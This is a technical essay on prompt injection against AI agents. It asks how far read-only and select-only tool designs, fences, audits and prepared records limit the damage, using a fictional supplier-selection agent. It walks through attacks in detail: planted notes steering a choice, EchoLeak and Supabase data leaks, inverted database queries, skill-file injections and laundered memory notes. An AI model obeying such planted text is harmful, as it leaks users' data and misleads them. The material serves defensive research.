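# How far read-only tool designs limit prompt injection in AI agents

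## Agents, stored records and injected text

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading what they return. Some tools act on the world, for example by sending email, deleting files or paying invoices. A read-only tool returns information, such as a web page or a database row, and is not meant to change anything outside the agent. A select-only design allows slightly more than reading. The agent's only consequential output is the identifier of an existing option, and fixed code handles the rest. Both designs can help against prompt injection, a security problem in which an outsider writes text that steers the agent against its user's intent. How much they help depends on what the injected text can still affect, which depends on how the agent runs.

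### How an agent runs

The model inside an agent produces only text. According to *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the developer specifies which operations exist and what form their inputs take, the model emits a structured request for one of them, and ordinary code runs it. The result then returns to the conversation. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, splits this cycle into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may retrieve background material from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It then generates a tool call, made up of a tool's name and parameters. The environment executes the call, the output joins the text the model already has, and the cycle starts again.

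The context consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier steps and whatever the tools have returned. It grows with every call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The input and output together must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can use for one inference call. During a long run, most of the context may well be text that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

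*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of attacks on agents with tools, gives an example of the whole cycle. A user asks a health application whether a certain dentist has good reviews. The agent calls the review tool with the dentist's identifier, and the tool returns a reviewer's name, a rating and the text of the review. The reviewer is an attacker, and the text is a request to book an appointment. The model must now produce its next output from a context that contains both the user's question and the attacker's request. If it calls the booking tool instead of just answering the question, the attack succeeds and the user has an appointment they never asked for.

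### No built-in line between data and instructions

Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3 would abandon a translation if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to ignore the directions above it. Willison traced the problem to developers joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. He compared it with SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, so a visitor can type a fragment of a command and have it executed.

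Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped for a language model that would also accept instructions and data separately, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. According to David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the reason is that a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, without treating instructions differently from data. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

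Developers label the system prompt, the user's turn and the tool's output, and they train models to rank one above another. But the labels are part of the same stream of tokens as everything else, and the model processes them with the same learned function. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) concludes that an attacker can forge any separation that depends only on token content and the model's own computation. Experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) are consistent with this. In the models they examined, the style of a passage affected the model's internal representation of its source more than its label did.

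A more formal version of the argument comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers. A model first turns each token into a vector by means of an embedding function, and it uses the same function for every token, whoever wrote it. The word "send" in a user's request and the word "send" in a stranger's note therefore start out as the same vector. Now suppose that an observer has one internal representation from the model and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method of guessing can reach is

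P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible guess is still wrong 5% of the time, and the error falls to zero only when there is no overlap at all.

Instructions and data share a vocabulary, so their raw vectors certainly overlap. In the model's later layers, where each representation also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap but do not prove it. Their result rules out only a guarantee and does not give the rate at which attacks succeed. The property they show cannot be guaranteed would stop irrelevant changes in how a text is encoded from affecting decisions about tools, refusals and stored memory, but it would still let the meaning of untrusted text affect them. A false statement in plain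 English could therefore influence those decisions even in a system that had this property.

The argument does not apply where a mechanism outside the model controls which operations may run. A restricted set of tools is a simple example. If the model requests a payment tool that the developer never supplied, no code will carry out the request.

### What the attacker wants

In Goodside's examples, the attacker typed to the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that an attacker could instead plant the text in a web page or document and wait for somebody else's application to retrieve it. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat system, among others, and named the technique indirect prompt injection. Here the term covers any text that someone plants in material an agent will read, in order to steer the agent against its user's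 intent. David C gives the everyday example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it for interview.

The attacks in the CV and the dentist's review have different aims. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) build this difference into a nine-dimension taxonomy of attacks. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise an unpaid invoice. In one attack, text in the invoice tells the agent to pay it, an action the user never requested. In the other, the text tells the agent to report a total of $50 instead of $500, so the agent does only what the user asked but gives a wrong summary. Chang and colleagues call the first aim tool-selection manipulation, which covers attacks that add, remove, replace or reorder actions. The second, content-only manipulation, leaves the sequence of actions unchanged but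 alters the arguments of a call or the wording of an answer. They count the final answer as an action, so the taxonomy includes attacks that change only its wording. They class an attack that changes both the sequence of actions and the content as tool-selection manipulation.

A model's resistance to one kind of attack can be a poor guide to its resistance to another. Chang and colleagues took the 40 user tasks in one part of AgentDojo, an established benchmark, drew one attack at random for each, and had a model write a variant of every case. The variants made the attack depend on a condition, kept it on the topic of the user's task, and aimed only to change content. GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-cost model with no added defence, resisted all 40 originals but fell to 7 of the 40 variants (17.5%). Its perfect score on the originals deserves little weight, because Chang and colleagues picked the model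 partly for its strong results on them. They also changed three properties at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the rise in successful attacks came from the change of aim.

A content-only attack can also have effects beyond the text on a screen. In one real case, the user of a command-line application asks about one customer in a spreadsheet. An instruction planted in a cell makes the model copy data from other rows into its answer as a control sequence. The macOS Terminal program interprets the sequence and sends the data out in a network request, although the model calls no tool to send anything. Whether an agent is read-only therefore depends partly on what other software does with its answers.

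### A purchasing agent and five suppliers

The example used from here on is a fictional company that uses an agent to choose suppliers on a trading platform. The agent has three tools: one lists the available records, one reads a record, and one selects a record by its identifier. After a selection, fixed code drafts an order with that supplier at the price in the record. All five records are precompiled, meaning that the platform built and stored them before the agent started and the agent cannot alter them.

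The purchasing manager asks the agent for 200 office chairs from the cheapest supplier that can deliver within 14 days and holds a valid fire-safety certificate. The manager tells the agent to base its choice on the platform's fields and explain it in a short message, including anything in the suppliers' notes that is relevant to delivery.

| Record | Price for 200 chairs | Delivery | Fire-safety certificate | Free text |
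|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9,400 | 10 days | valid | note by supplier A |
| B | $8,900 | 21 days | valid | note by supplier B |
| C | $9,900 | 12 days | valid | note by supplier C |
| D | $11,800 | 9 days | valid | note by supplier D |
| E | $8,700 | 12 days | expired | note by supplier E |

Supplier A is the right choice. B is cheaper but too slow, and E is cheaper still but has no valid certificate. D is the attacker.

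The platform sets or checks each record's structured fields, which hold the price, delivery time and certificate status. The supplier writes the free-text note and can put anything in it. Zhan and colleagues made the same distinction in the dentist's reviews. They planted text in the content of a review but left the reviewer's name and rating unchanged, reasoning that an attacker could modify only the content. D therefore can't lower its listed price or change A's record, but it can write in its note that the agent must select record D, or that the listed prices leave out a handling fee that only D waives.

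D's knowledge follows the threat model in *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon benchmark in which the attackers are ordinary participants such as vendors, buyers and sellers. D writes its note before the agent runs. It knows how the platform lays out its records and can foresee that agents will read the note when they compare suppliers. It does not know the manager's exact request or its rivals' confidential information, which here includes their prices. It cannot change the manager's request or the system prompt, watch the model's reasoning or intercept a tool call. Because the manager has named the platform's fields as the basis for the choice, a note that tries to settle the choice exceeds its writer's authority, and Zhang and colleagues define an injection by that criterion.

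D's main aim is to have the agent select record D. In the taxonomy's terms, this is usually content-only manipulation, since the agent would call the selection tool anyway and the attack changes only the identifier it passes. A note could also remove actions from the task by persuading the agent to select at once, without reading the remaining records, but it could not add any beyond the three that exist. As a lesser aim, D might try to get a false statement into the message to the manager, for example that A often delivers late, even if the agent selects A. A change to either the choice or the message is a redirection, because planted text has caused it but it stays within the options the agent already had.

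Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's predefined outcome occurs. A selection of D and a false message to the manager are different outcomes and need separate counts. Zhang and colleagues score attack success independently of whether the agent completes the user's task, because the two results can differ. If the agent selects A in 83 of 100 attacked runs, D in 12 and C in 5, the attack success rate is 12%. The manager gets the wrong supplier in 17% of runs, because C is also a wrong choice, though not the one the attacker wanted.

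An agent may select D by mistake, so a fair test also needs runs with a harmless note. If the agent selects D in 3 of 100 such runs, the planted text accounts for about 9 of the 12 percentage points. The rate also depends on which runs are counted. Zhan and colleagues exclude runs with no usable output from their main measure, so if 20 of the 100 runs had failed in that way, 12 successes would give a rate of 15%, compared with 12% over all runs. D also cannot ensure that its note meets a suitable request, because it does not know what the manager will ask. Zhang and colleagues pair every attack with a task that reaches the targeted decision, so their rates apply only when such a match occurs and do not measure the chance that an ordinary purchase goes wrong.

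David C equates the possible damage from an injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. That damage could be large for an agent with a mailbox and a bank account. The purchasing agent can only list records, read them and choose one of five, so the records limit the loss on a single order. But in 2023 Greshake and colleagues had already described harms that an attacker can cause without a tool that writes: false summaries, hidden sources, disinformation and undisclosed advertisements. They attributed the danger to the model's position between a user and the information the user wants, and a read-only agent is in that same position. This raises the question of which harms disappear when an agent cannot write, and which remain because somebody still relies on what it picks and reports.

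## What read-only and select-only tools prevent, and what they leave open

An agent without a write tool cannot send an email or delete a file for an attacker. Planted text may still change what the agent picks, depending on when the model reads that text. In some select-only designs, the model never reads stored text. The purchasing agent reads the suppliers' notes before selecting, so its guarantee is weaker.

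### Selecting without reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of restricting an agent so that injected text cannot trigger a harmful action. Of these, the action-selector pattern is closest to a select-only tool. A developer writes a fixed list of actions. In the paper's example, a customer-service chatbot can only retrieve a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the settings panel to change a password or payment details. The customer types a request in ordinary language, and the model translates it into one or more actions from the list, which ordinary code then runs.

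The guarantee depends on a condition the paper states explicitly, that nothing an action returns goes back to the model. In a case study of a furniture shop's chatbot, the system sends the result to the customer instead. The action may run over untrusted data, such as a file containing an injection, but only after the model has selected the action. For an assistant that finds and moves files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this design trivially immune to prompt injection because the model never processes the data.

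Write s for the developer's instructions, u for the user's request, x for the planted text and a for the action the model picks. In an action selector,

P(a | s, u, x) = P(a | s, u)

The planted text x drops out of the equation because the model never receives it. The equation holds for any model, however easy to manipulate, as long as the user's input u doesn't contain x. If a customer pastes a stranger's text into the chat, x becomes part of u and can affect which action the model picks, but it still can't add an action to the list of available actions.

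The pattern is restrictive. In the file assistant, most of the work shifts to writing the predefined commands, and the user loses most of the benefit of a model that could search by meaning. The chatbot blocks an honest request if its developers did not foresee anything like it.

For the purchasing agent, the platform could supply one template, "select the cheapest record with delivery within __ days and a valid __ certificate", and the model would fill the gaps with "14" and "fire-safety". Code would run the query over the structured fields and return record A, whatever D had written. But the manager also asked for anything in the notes that bears on delivery, and the model could no longer provide it. The code could attach A's note to the message without the model reading it, and leave the manager to judge it. Each gap in a template also multiplies the number of possible actions, so the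 developer has to check the values each gap accepts as well as the list itself.

As built, the purchasing agent reads all five notes before it selects, so x is in its context and the equation no longer holds. It looks like an action selector from the outside because its only consequential output is an identifier. The absence of write tools also helps little in another case from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a product recommender that searches an online shop and summarises the reviews. They rate the version that feeds raw reviews to the model as highly susceptible, because a reviewer can tell it to recommend one product or to discredit another.

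Their remedy for the recommender is to give each review its own model call, which can only assign the review to fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". A further step then combines the results. For the suppliers, the same design would stop D's note from damaging A's rating. D could still inflate its own rating, but it could also do that with an ordinary flattering note.

### How much a wrong selection can cost

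When the model does read before selecting, the fixed list still provides a guarantee. Let R be the set of records and c(r) the full cost to the company if the agent selects record r. Let p(r) be the probability of selecting r when all the notes are harmless, and q(r) the probability when one of them contains planted text. The text can turn p into almost any other distribution q, but only over the same set R. The expected extra cost is

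Δ = Σ q(r) c(r) − Σ p(r) c(r)

Each sum is an average of the same costs. The first cannot be higher than the cost of the worst record, and the second cannot be lower than the cost of the best, so

Δ ≤ c(worst) − c(best)

For the suppliers, the full cost has to include what happens after the order. The later costs below are invented for the example.

| Record | Listed price | Later costs | Full cost |
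|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9,400 | $600, delivery and assembly | $10,000 |
| C | $9,900 | $500, delivery and assembly | $10,400 |
| B | $8,900 | $2,100, mostly hired chairs during the delay | $11,000 |
| E | $8,700 | $3,800, mostly a new fire test | $12,500 |
| D | $11,800 | $4,200, mostly repairs and replacements | $16,000 |

Suppose the agent selects D in 2% of runs with harmless notes and in 60% of runs with D's planted note, and that all of the additional selections of D replace selections of A. The expected extra cost per order is 0.58 × ($16,000 − $10,000) = $3,480. The maximum is $6,000, which would occur only if the agent always selected A without the attack and always selected D with it.

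The total variation distance from the previous section gives a tighter limit on Δ. It measures how much probability the planted text has moved, here 0.58, and Δ can be no greater than that distance times the difference between the worst cost and the best. The example meets this limit exactly because all the probability moves from the cheapest record to the most expensive. If the probability had come from C instead, the extra cost would have been $3,248. But the distance has to be measured, and a better-written note might move more probability, so only the $6,000 limit holds for every possible note.

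The ceiling depends on conditions that a deployment can easily break. The set R must be fixed before the attacker acts, but on an open platform D might register a sixth record worse than the other five. The costs must also not depend on the planted text. If the code that drafts the order took the price from the supplier's note instead of the price field, D could raise the cost as well as the chance of being selected. A run that ends with no selection needs its own line in the table, because leaving the office without chairs also has a cost. The ceiling is per order, so a hundred such orders have a ceiling of $600,000.

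The platform may also lack data on the true costs. Its price fields range from $8,700 to $11,800, which suggests a ceiling of $3,100. The real ceiling is about twice that because of repairs, delays and fire tests, which no field records.

Restricting an agent to selecting existing records gives little protection if one of those records is dangerous. A maintenance agent might choose among five stored procedures, four of which restart a service and one of which erases a disk. Like the purchasing agent, it can only select, but it could destroy everything on the disk. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess their chatbot, they presume that every request on its list is safe to execute. A developer who cannot presume this has to remove the dangerous entry or require a person to approve it, which reduces the worst damage the agent can do alone.

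### Withdrawing tools after an untrusted read

Some tasks need a write tool at one stage and untrusted text at a later one, so a monitor can remove the tool in between. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses this arrangement formally and checks the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying mathematics. The monitor is ordinary code that every tool call and every untrusted read must pass through. It keeps a set C of tools and allows calls only to those. At the first untrusted read, it deletes a fixed set F from C, a step Dongol calls a fence.

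In one of his examples, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. Without a fence, the model may follow the instruction and send the number to the attacker's server. If the fetch tool is in F, reading the email removes the tool, and the monitor denies the injected call.

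Dongol defines what the fence guarantees by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content but the user's secrets differ, and so does what the attacker observes. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent has all the same leaks. A calendar assistant that is supposed to send Alice's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting can therefore be relatively secure even though it discloses private data, because the reference agent discloses the same data in response to a genuine request.

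The theorem states that a fence makes every plan relatively secure if F contains every tool an injection can call and nothing restores those tools later. It covers a model that follows any instruction it reads, provided that each injection produces a single call and the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which cannot depend on a secret. The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that reach it but not their timing.

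Dongol compares three plans that lock an agent's sending tool at different points. If the agent locks the tool after reading both the email and a secret, an injected call can send the secret before the lock. If it locks the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injected call can still send private data left in memory from an earlier session. If it locks the tool before reading the email, an injected call can't send anything.

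A fence can also stop an agent from doing its job. An agent that must reply to an email after reading it can't do so if the sending tool is in F. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that denied every call would be perfectly secure by this standard, so Dongol says that task completion needs a separate check. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the loss can be in a related family of defences, which label data as trusted or untrusted and restrict what the agent may do once untrusted data has entered its context. Such defences have cut task completion by up to 30% on the AgentDojo benchmark.

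A fence on the purchasing agent's selection tool would block the tool as soon as the agent read the first note, so the agent could never select anything unless it changed the order of its work. It could compare the platform's fields, select A, and only then open A's note to write the message to the manager. D's note would not enter the context before the choice, so the equation for the action selector would hold again, at least for the selection. The platform would have to serve the fields and the notes separately, whereas the current tool returns the whole record. This argument rests on the order of events, not on Dongol's theorem, which applies to leaks and requires a plan fixed before the first untrusted read. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes.

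A wrong supplier is a failure of integrity, in which the attacker causes an effect instead of learning a secret. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the fence theorem to this kind of harm. An agent has relative integrity if, whenever anything other than the user's trusted inputs changes what it does, the reference agent could have done the same given those trusted inputs and some untrusted content. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice says to pay Mallory a further £1,000, an agent that obeys breaks relative integrity, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. An agent that obeys an invoice saying to change the payee to Mallory keeps relative integrity, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the payee field named her.

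So the property can accept an outcome that the user would certainly call an attack. For the purchasing agent, the result depends on what information the reference agent may use from a note. If it may use a supplier's claims about handling fees, some note could honestly lead it to D, and a selection of D passes. If the plan allows it to choose only on the platform's fields, no note leads it to D, and the same selection fails. A formal guarantee of this kind inherits any weakness in the plan, and Dongol says that an attack that works equally well on the reference agent needs to be fixed in the plan.

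### Reads that carry data out

Alice's agent leaked her account number through a tool that only fetches web pages. The tool counts as read-only because its purpose is to return information, but to fetch a page it has to send the page's address to the server. Anyone who can influence that address can put data in it, and whoever runs the server receives the data.

An agent without a fetching tool can still leak data if other software fetches things for it. In EchoLeak, a published attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Dongol models, an email told Copilot to put the user's data in the address of an image in its answer. The user's client then requested the image to display it, sending the data with the request. The spreadsheet attack described earlier used a terminal program in the same way. By Dongol's definitions, EchoLeak breaks confidentiality but preserves integrity, because Copilot places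 such images in its answers anyway.

Even when a request carries no data in its address, an attacker who runs the server can see from its log which page the agent requested and when. Dongol's model includes such an attacker. For example, an agent that opens one supplier's brochure only after ruling out the others would reveal to that supplier that its competitors had been ruled out.

The purchasing agent's three tools give D no such channel, as long as its records stay on the platform. If the platform added a tool that opens links to suppliers' brochures, D could use its note to tell the agent to open a link on D's own server with the rival prices in the address. If the agent complied, D would learn those confidential prices. The $6,000 ceiling would not cover that loss, because it counts only the consequences of a selection. A tool that accepts a record's identifier and looks up a stored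 address is safer than one that accepts any address the model writes, but D could still tell from its server that someone had opened the brochure.

### Permitted queries, wrong answers

A query can serve an attacker even if it stays inside the database and changes nothing. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, using agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Their agents write a short program that calls the tools, instead of calling them one at a time. The test database held people's passkeys and the doors each one opens.

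In the first attack, the server offered a schema file describing the database's layout. The file's name included an instruction for the agent to read it before planning, and its description included an instruction to apply NOT to the user's condition. The user asked for everyone with access to door C. The agent wrote a query for every entry where the door was not C, ran it, and reported success. No permission rule would have caught this, because the correct and inverted queries use the same tool on the same tables with the same rights.

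The other attack needed no instruction. The user asked which doors Emma could open. When the agent requested Emma's passkey, a lookup tool under the attacker's control returned John's, and the agent used it in its next query. That query returned an accurate list of John's doors, which appeared under Emma's name. Felendler and colleagues point out that the program looks correct on inspection because the fault lies in a value passed from one tool to the next.

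The security tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both old models by late 2026, and the reported success rates were consistent across the two. The attackers also control more than D's single note. In one case they control a file that describes the database, and in the other a tool that answers lookups. The experiments show that a harmless-looking read can produce a false answer, but they don't measure how often a supplier's note would do so.

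The harm comes when somebody acts on the answer. A building manager who receives the inverted list might remove access from people who should keep it, or leave it with someone who should have lost it. The purchasing manager may read that A often delivers late, cancel the draft order and buy from D directly. The agent selected the right record, so the loss calculated from its selection is zero, but the manager has tools that the agent lacks. A note could also persuade the agent to pass on a telephone number for "priority orders", and the five records don't limit what the manager can agree to on that call.

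Showing sources only partly helps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a recommender that must cite a review for every advantage and drawback it lists, so a user can check that a recommended product has the claimed qualities. The citations may not explain why the recommender passed over other products, so an attack that discredits a rival could go unnoticed. In the purchasing example, the manager could verify a quoted remark in D's note without learning that it led the agent to drop A.

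### Text passed to a second agent

The reader who acts on the answer may be another agent. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) tracked planted text as it passed from one agent to another. Each injection contained a unique token, the canary, so that software could find it wherever it appeared. The study covers several routes by which text can reach an agent and comprises 950 runs, including 256 clean controls, with five models.

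In the relevant scenario, a first agent reads a poisoned web page and writes a summary to a shared memory. A second agent reads the summary and can send a report by email. The first agent can contact the outside world only by fetching pages, so writing the summary looks harmless. Wang recorded whether the canary reached the shared memory, whether the second agent read it, and whether it appeared in an outgoing call.

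| Model used for both agents | Runs in which the canary reached an outgoing call |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |

The canary leaked in every run where it entered the shared memory. The models differed in what they wrote to that memory. Both Claude models left the planted text out of their summaries in all 40 runs, which is compatible with a true copying rate of up to about 8%. When the first agent did copy the text, the second agent could read it and was also able to send data out.

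The counts show that the route exists, but they are a poor guide to how often it works today, because all five models date from 2025 or earlier, the attacks were undisguised, and eight runs is a small sample. The measure also counts the canary in any outgoing call, so it cannot by itself distinguish a message to the attacker from an ordinary report that happened to repeat the token. In a pilot with different models in the two positions, Wang found signs that Claude's resistance lay in what it wrote and did not extend to text that another model had already stored. The pilot had only three runs per combination, so this result is only a reason to repeat the test.

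A second agent might read the purchasing agent's message and pay a deposit. The purchasing agent would still have only three tools, but they would no longer limit the harm an attack could do, because planted text in the message could reach a payment tool. To know what a read-only agent can cause, a developer has to follow its output to the point where someone or something acts on it.

### Whether an injected read is harmless

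Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, builds an audit that compares an agent's tool calls with what the user's request should require. Before the agent reads anything, a model writes down which tools the request should need, in what order, and with which arguments. Code then checks every call against this plan, which Shavit calls an intent graph. The full audit flagged something in 40% of harmless tasks, and many of the false alarms were triggered by simple lookups.

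Shavit therefore sorted the 69 tools in AgentDojo by hand into 44 local reads, which read the user's own mail, calendar, files and similar data; one external read, which fetches a web page; and 24 writes or outward actions. Local reads skip the audit because, he reasons, damage comes only when the agent later changes something or sends data out, and the audit still checks those calls. The external read stays under audit because the web address it requests can carry data out, and he reports that exempting it weakens security.

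The data leak at Supabase, a database host, fits his reasoning well. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, lists the leak among the incidents it reconstructs. It also describes the general pattern, in which an attacker uses an agent's read-only access to trigger a write. General Analysis, a security firm, had demonstrated the Supabase leak in 2025 on a test project with dummy data. The attacker filed a support ticket that contained instructions for a coding agent. When a developer asked the agent to show the latest tickets, it read access tokens from a private table and inserted them into the ticket as a reply, where the attacker could see them. The agent's credential allowed it to read and write every table.

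With a read-only credential, the database would have rejected the insertion, however convincing the ticket was, and the tokens would not have appeared in the thread. But the agent would still have read the tokens into its context, and could have leaked them through a URL it fetched, an image link or a later message. Limiting the credential to the tickets table would have prevented the read as well. Labeling a tool "read-only" provides neither protection if the credential behind it can write.

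Shavit's figures support the claim less than they seem to. He replayed logged runs of a GPT-4o agent from 2024. The full audit cut attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%, and exempting local reads from the audit did not change success at the harmful step. But he defines the harmful step as the first malicious call that is not a local read, on the grounds that this is where an attack does its damage. The measure therefore assumes what the claim asserts, and it could not count damage from an attack whose only effect was a bad read. The replay also shows only what the audit would have flagged, not what the agent would have tried next. A small live trial with a current agent produced no successful attacks even without the audit, so it could not settle the question.

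The inverted query is a direct counterexample, because it is a local read with no write after it, yet the user gets a false answer. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether the user's task justifies each action, and counts reading a secret, or a file unrelated to the task, as an unauthorised effect in itself. The guard also keeps a history of calls so that it can react when a network request follows the read of a secret. Stricter checks on reads bring back some of the false alarms that Shavit wanted to avoid.

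A write the user requested can also cause harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that replies to an email from the attacker. A hidden instruction makes it first search for other sensitive information and include it in the reply. The search is a local read, and the reply uses the tool and recipient that a plan drawn up beforehand would have listed. An audit of tools and recipients would not stop either step, though one that checked the content of the reply might.

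The purchasing agent has the same gap. It reads D's note because the manager's task calls for it, so there is no injected read to detect. Selecting a record is a write under Shavit's classification, and his audit would check it. But his plans fix an argument only where the user's request determines its value, and leave it open where the agent has to look the value up. The manager never named a supplier, so a plan for this task would let the agent call the selection tool with any of the five identifiers, including D's.

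## What preparing records or plans in advance adds

A developer can have both the records and the plan prepared before an agent reads untrusted text. A platform can extract, check and store the records, which limits the text that reaches the model. A model can write the plan from the user's request alone, which limits what the untrusted text can change once the model reads it. The purchasing agent has prepared records, but it has no prepared plan because its model chooses a supplier after reading all five notes.

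### From source text to stored record

A precompiled record is often made from a document an outsider wrote. Suppose supplier D sends the trading platform a brochure. Software extracts the price, delivery time and certificate status, and converts each to a fixed type, such as a dollar amount or a choice between "valid" and "expired". A model might then summarise the rest of the brochure in a short note. The platform stores the fields and the note, and agents read them weeks later.

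Giving each field a type removes most of what an attacker could write. If D puts "select record D" where the price should be, the conversion to a number fails and the sentence never reaches an agent. A field with two permitted values lets D send only one of two messages, and neither is an instruction. But a value of the right type can still be false. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that when a model extracts values from text, checking its output against a schema constrains the form, but the value may be wrong. If a model read D's brochure to find the price, a planted sentence could make it return $8,000 instead of $11,800. The field would hold a valid number, and the purchasing agent would take it for the platform's own figure. The running example rules this out only because the platform sets or checks the fields itself.

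Declaring a field as text excludes very little. Piet and colleagues note that it doesn't establish whether the field holds a price, an account identifier or untrusted prose. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a typed product record in which the price and rating are numbers and the stock status is yes or no, but the product name is plain text. On an open marketplace the seller writes that name, so "office chair, the only model that meets the fire rules" would pass every type check.

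One remaining free-text field can undo much of the benefit, because the model reads it alongside the typed ones. The platform could drop the suppliers' notes, but the manager would lose the remarks on delivery. It could also reduce each note to two dates, "closed from" and "closed until". Supplier D could then lie about its holidays but could no longer argue for its own record. However, the platform would have to foresee which remarks will matter to a buyer.

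### Planted lines that survive a rewrite

A platform that keeps the prose could have a model clean it before storage. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, tested this on skill files, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of task. Users can install these files from public marketplaces, so an attacker can publish one with an extra instruction in it. Before each session, a reviewing model rewrote the files and tried to remove any planted instructions. The test set paired 48 injections with ordinary tasks to make 139 cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both reviewer and agent, successful attacks fell from 50 cases (36.0%) to 10 (7.2%).

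The reviewer removed 82.4% of the planted instructions but rewrote the other 17.6% as apparently legitimate documentation. It presented an attacker's server for collecting the user's documents as a "backup endpoint" in the workflow, and a planted password as a "document protection" step for spreadsheets. Fujinuma and colleagues attribute these failures to the reviewer seeing each file without the user's task, which left it unable to tell whether a backup step belonged there. Once the file was stored, the agent had only the reviewer's version.

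Rewording the attacks made the defence weaker. On 43 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, the researchers also translated the files into Spanish and Japanese and disguised the instructions in three other ways. An attack counted as successful if at least one phrasing worked in two of three runs. By that measure the attacker succeeded in 81.4% of cases without the rewrite and 39.5% with it. (Rewriting a file at the moment the agent requests it is a separate defence with its own results.)

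The rewrite also removed legitimate material. The reviewer deleted all 150 supporting files and tried to merge their content into the main ones. Skills for PowerPoint lost 58% of their text, and those for Word lost 52%. About half of the rewritten files referred the agent to documents that no longer existed. Sonnet 4.5 still completed more tasks than before (87%, up from 80%), but the completion rates of the other two models tested fell by five to seven percentage points.

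Injected instructions are hard for a reviewer to spot in skill files, because those files consist of instructions. A command in a supplier's note would be easier to spot. D's claim about a handling fee would still be hard to catch, because buyers expect notes to discuss fees, and a reviewer without access to the real charges would have little reason to delete it.

### Summaries that erase an origin

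Even an accurate summary can help an attacker if it no longer shows who made the claim. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that saves notes for later sessions. The agent reads a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up, and it writes this down in its own words. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves what looks like its own note and sends the list.

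Louck calls this laundering and also tests two other routes. A trusted tool can return text that an attacker supplied, so the text appears to come from the tool. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places so that it seems corroborated. All three could happen on the trading platform. For example, if its summarising model stores "listed prices exclude a handling fee, which supplier D waives" under the heading "platform remarks", D's claim appears to come from the platform.

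Louck compared several rules for deciding whether a stored memory may trigger an action such as a payment. Content scoring rates how suspicious the memory looks. A lineage rule traces the memory through recorded links to the items it came from. A capability rule tracks trust within one session but treats stored memory as clean. The table gives attack success rates pooled over eight models, most of them from 2025.

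| Rule | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Capability | 84% | 68% |
| Origin fixed when the memory is written | 0% | 0% |

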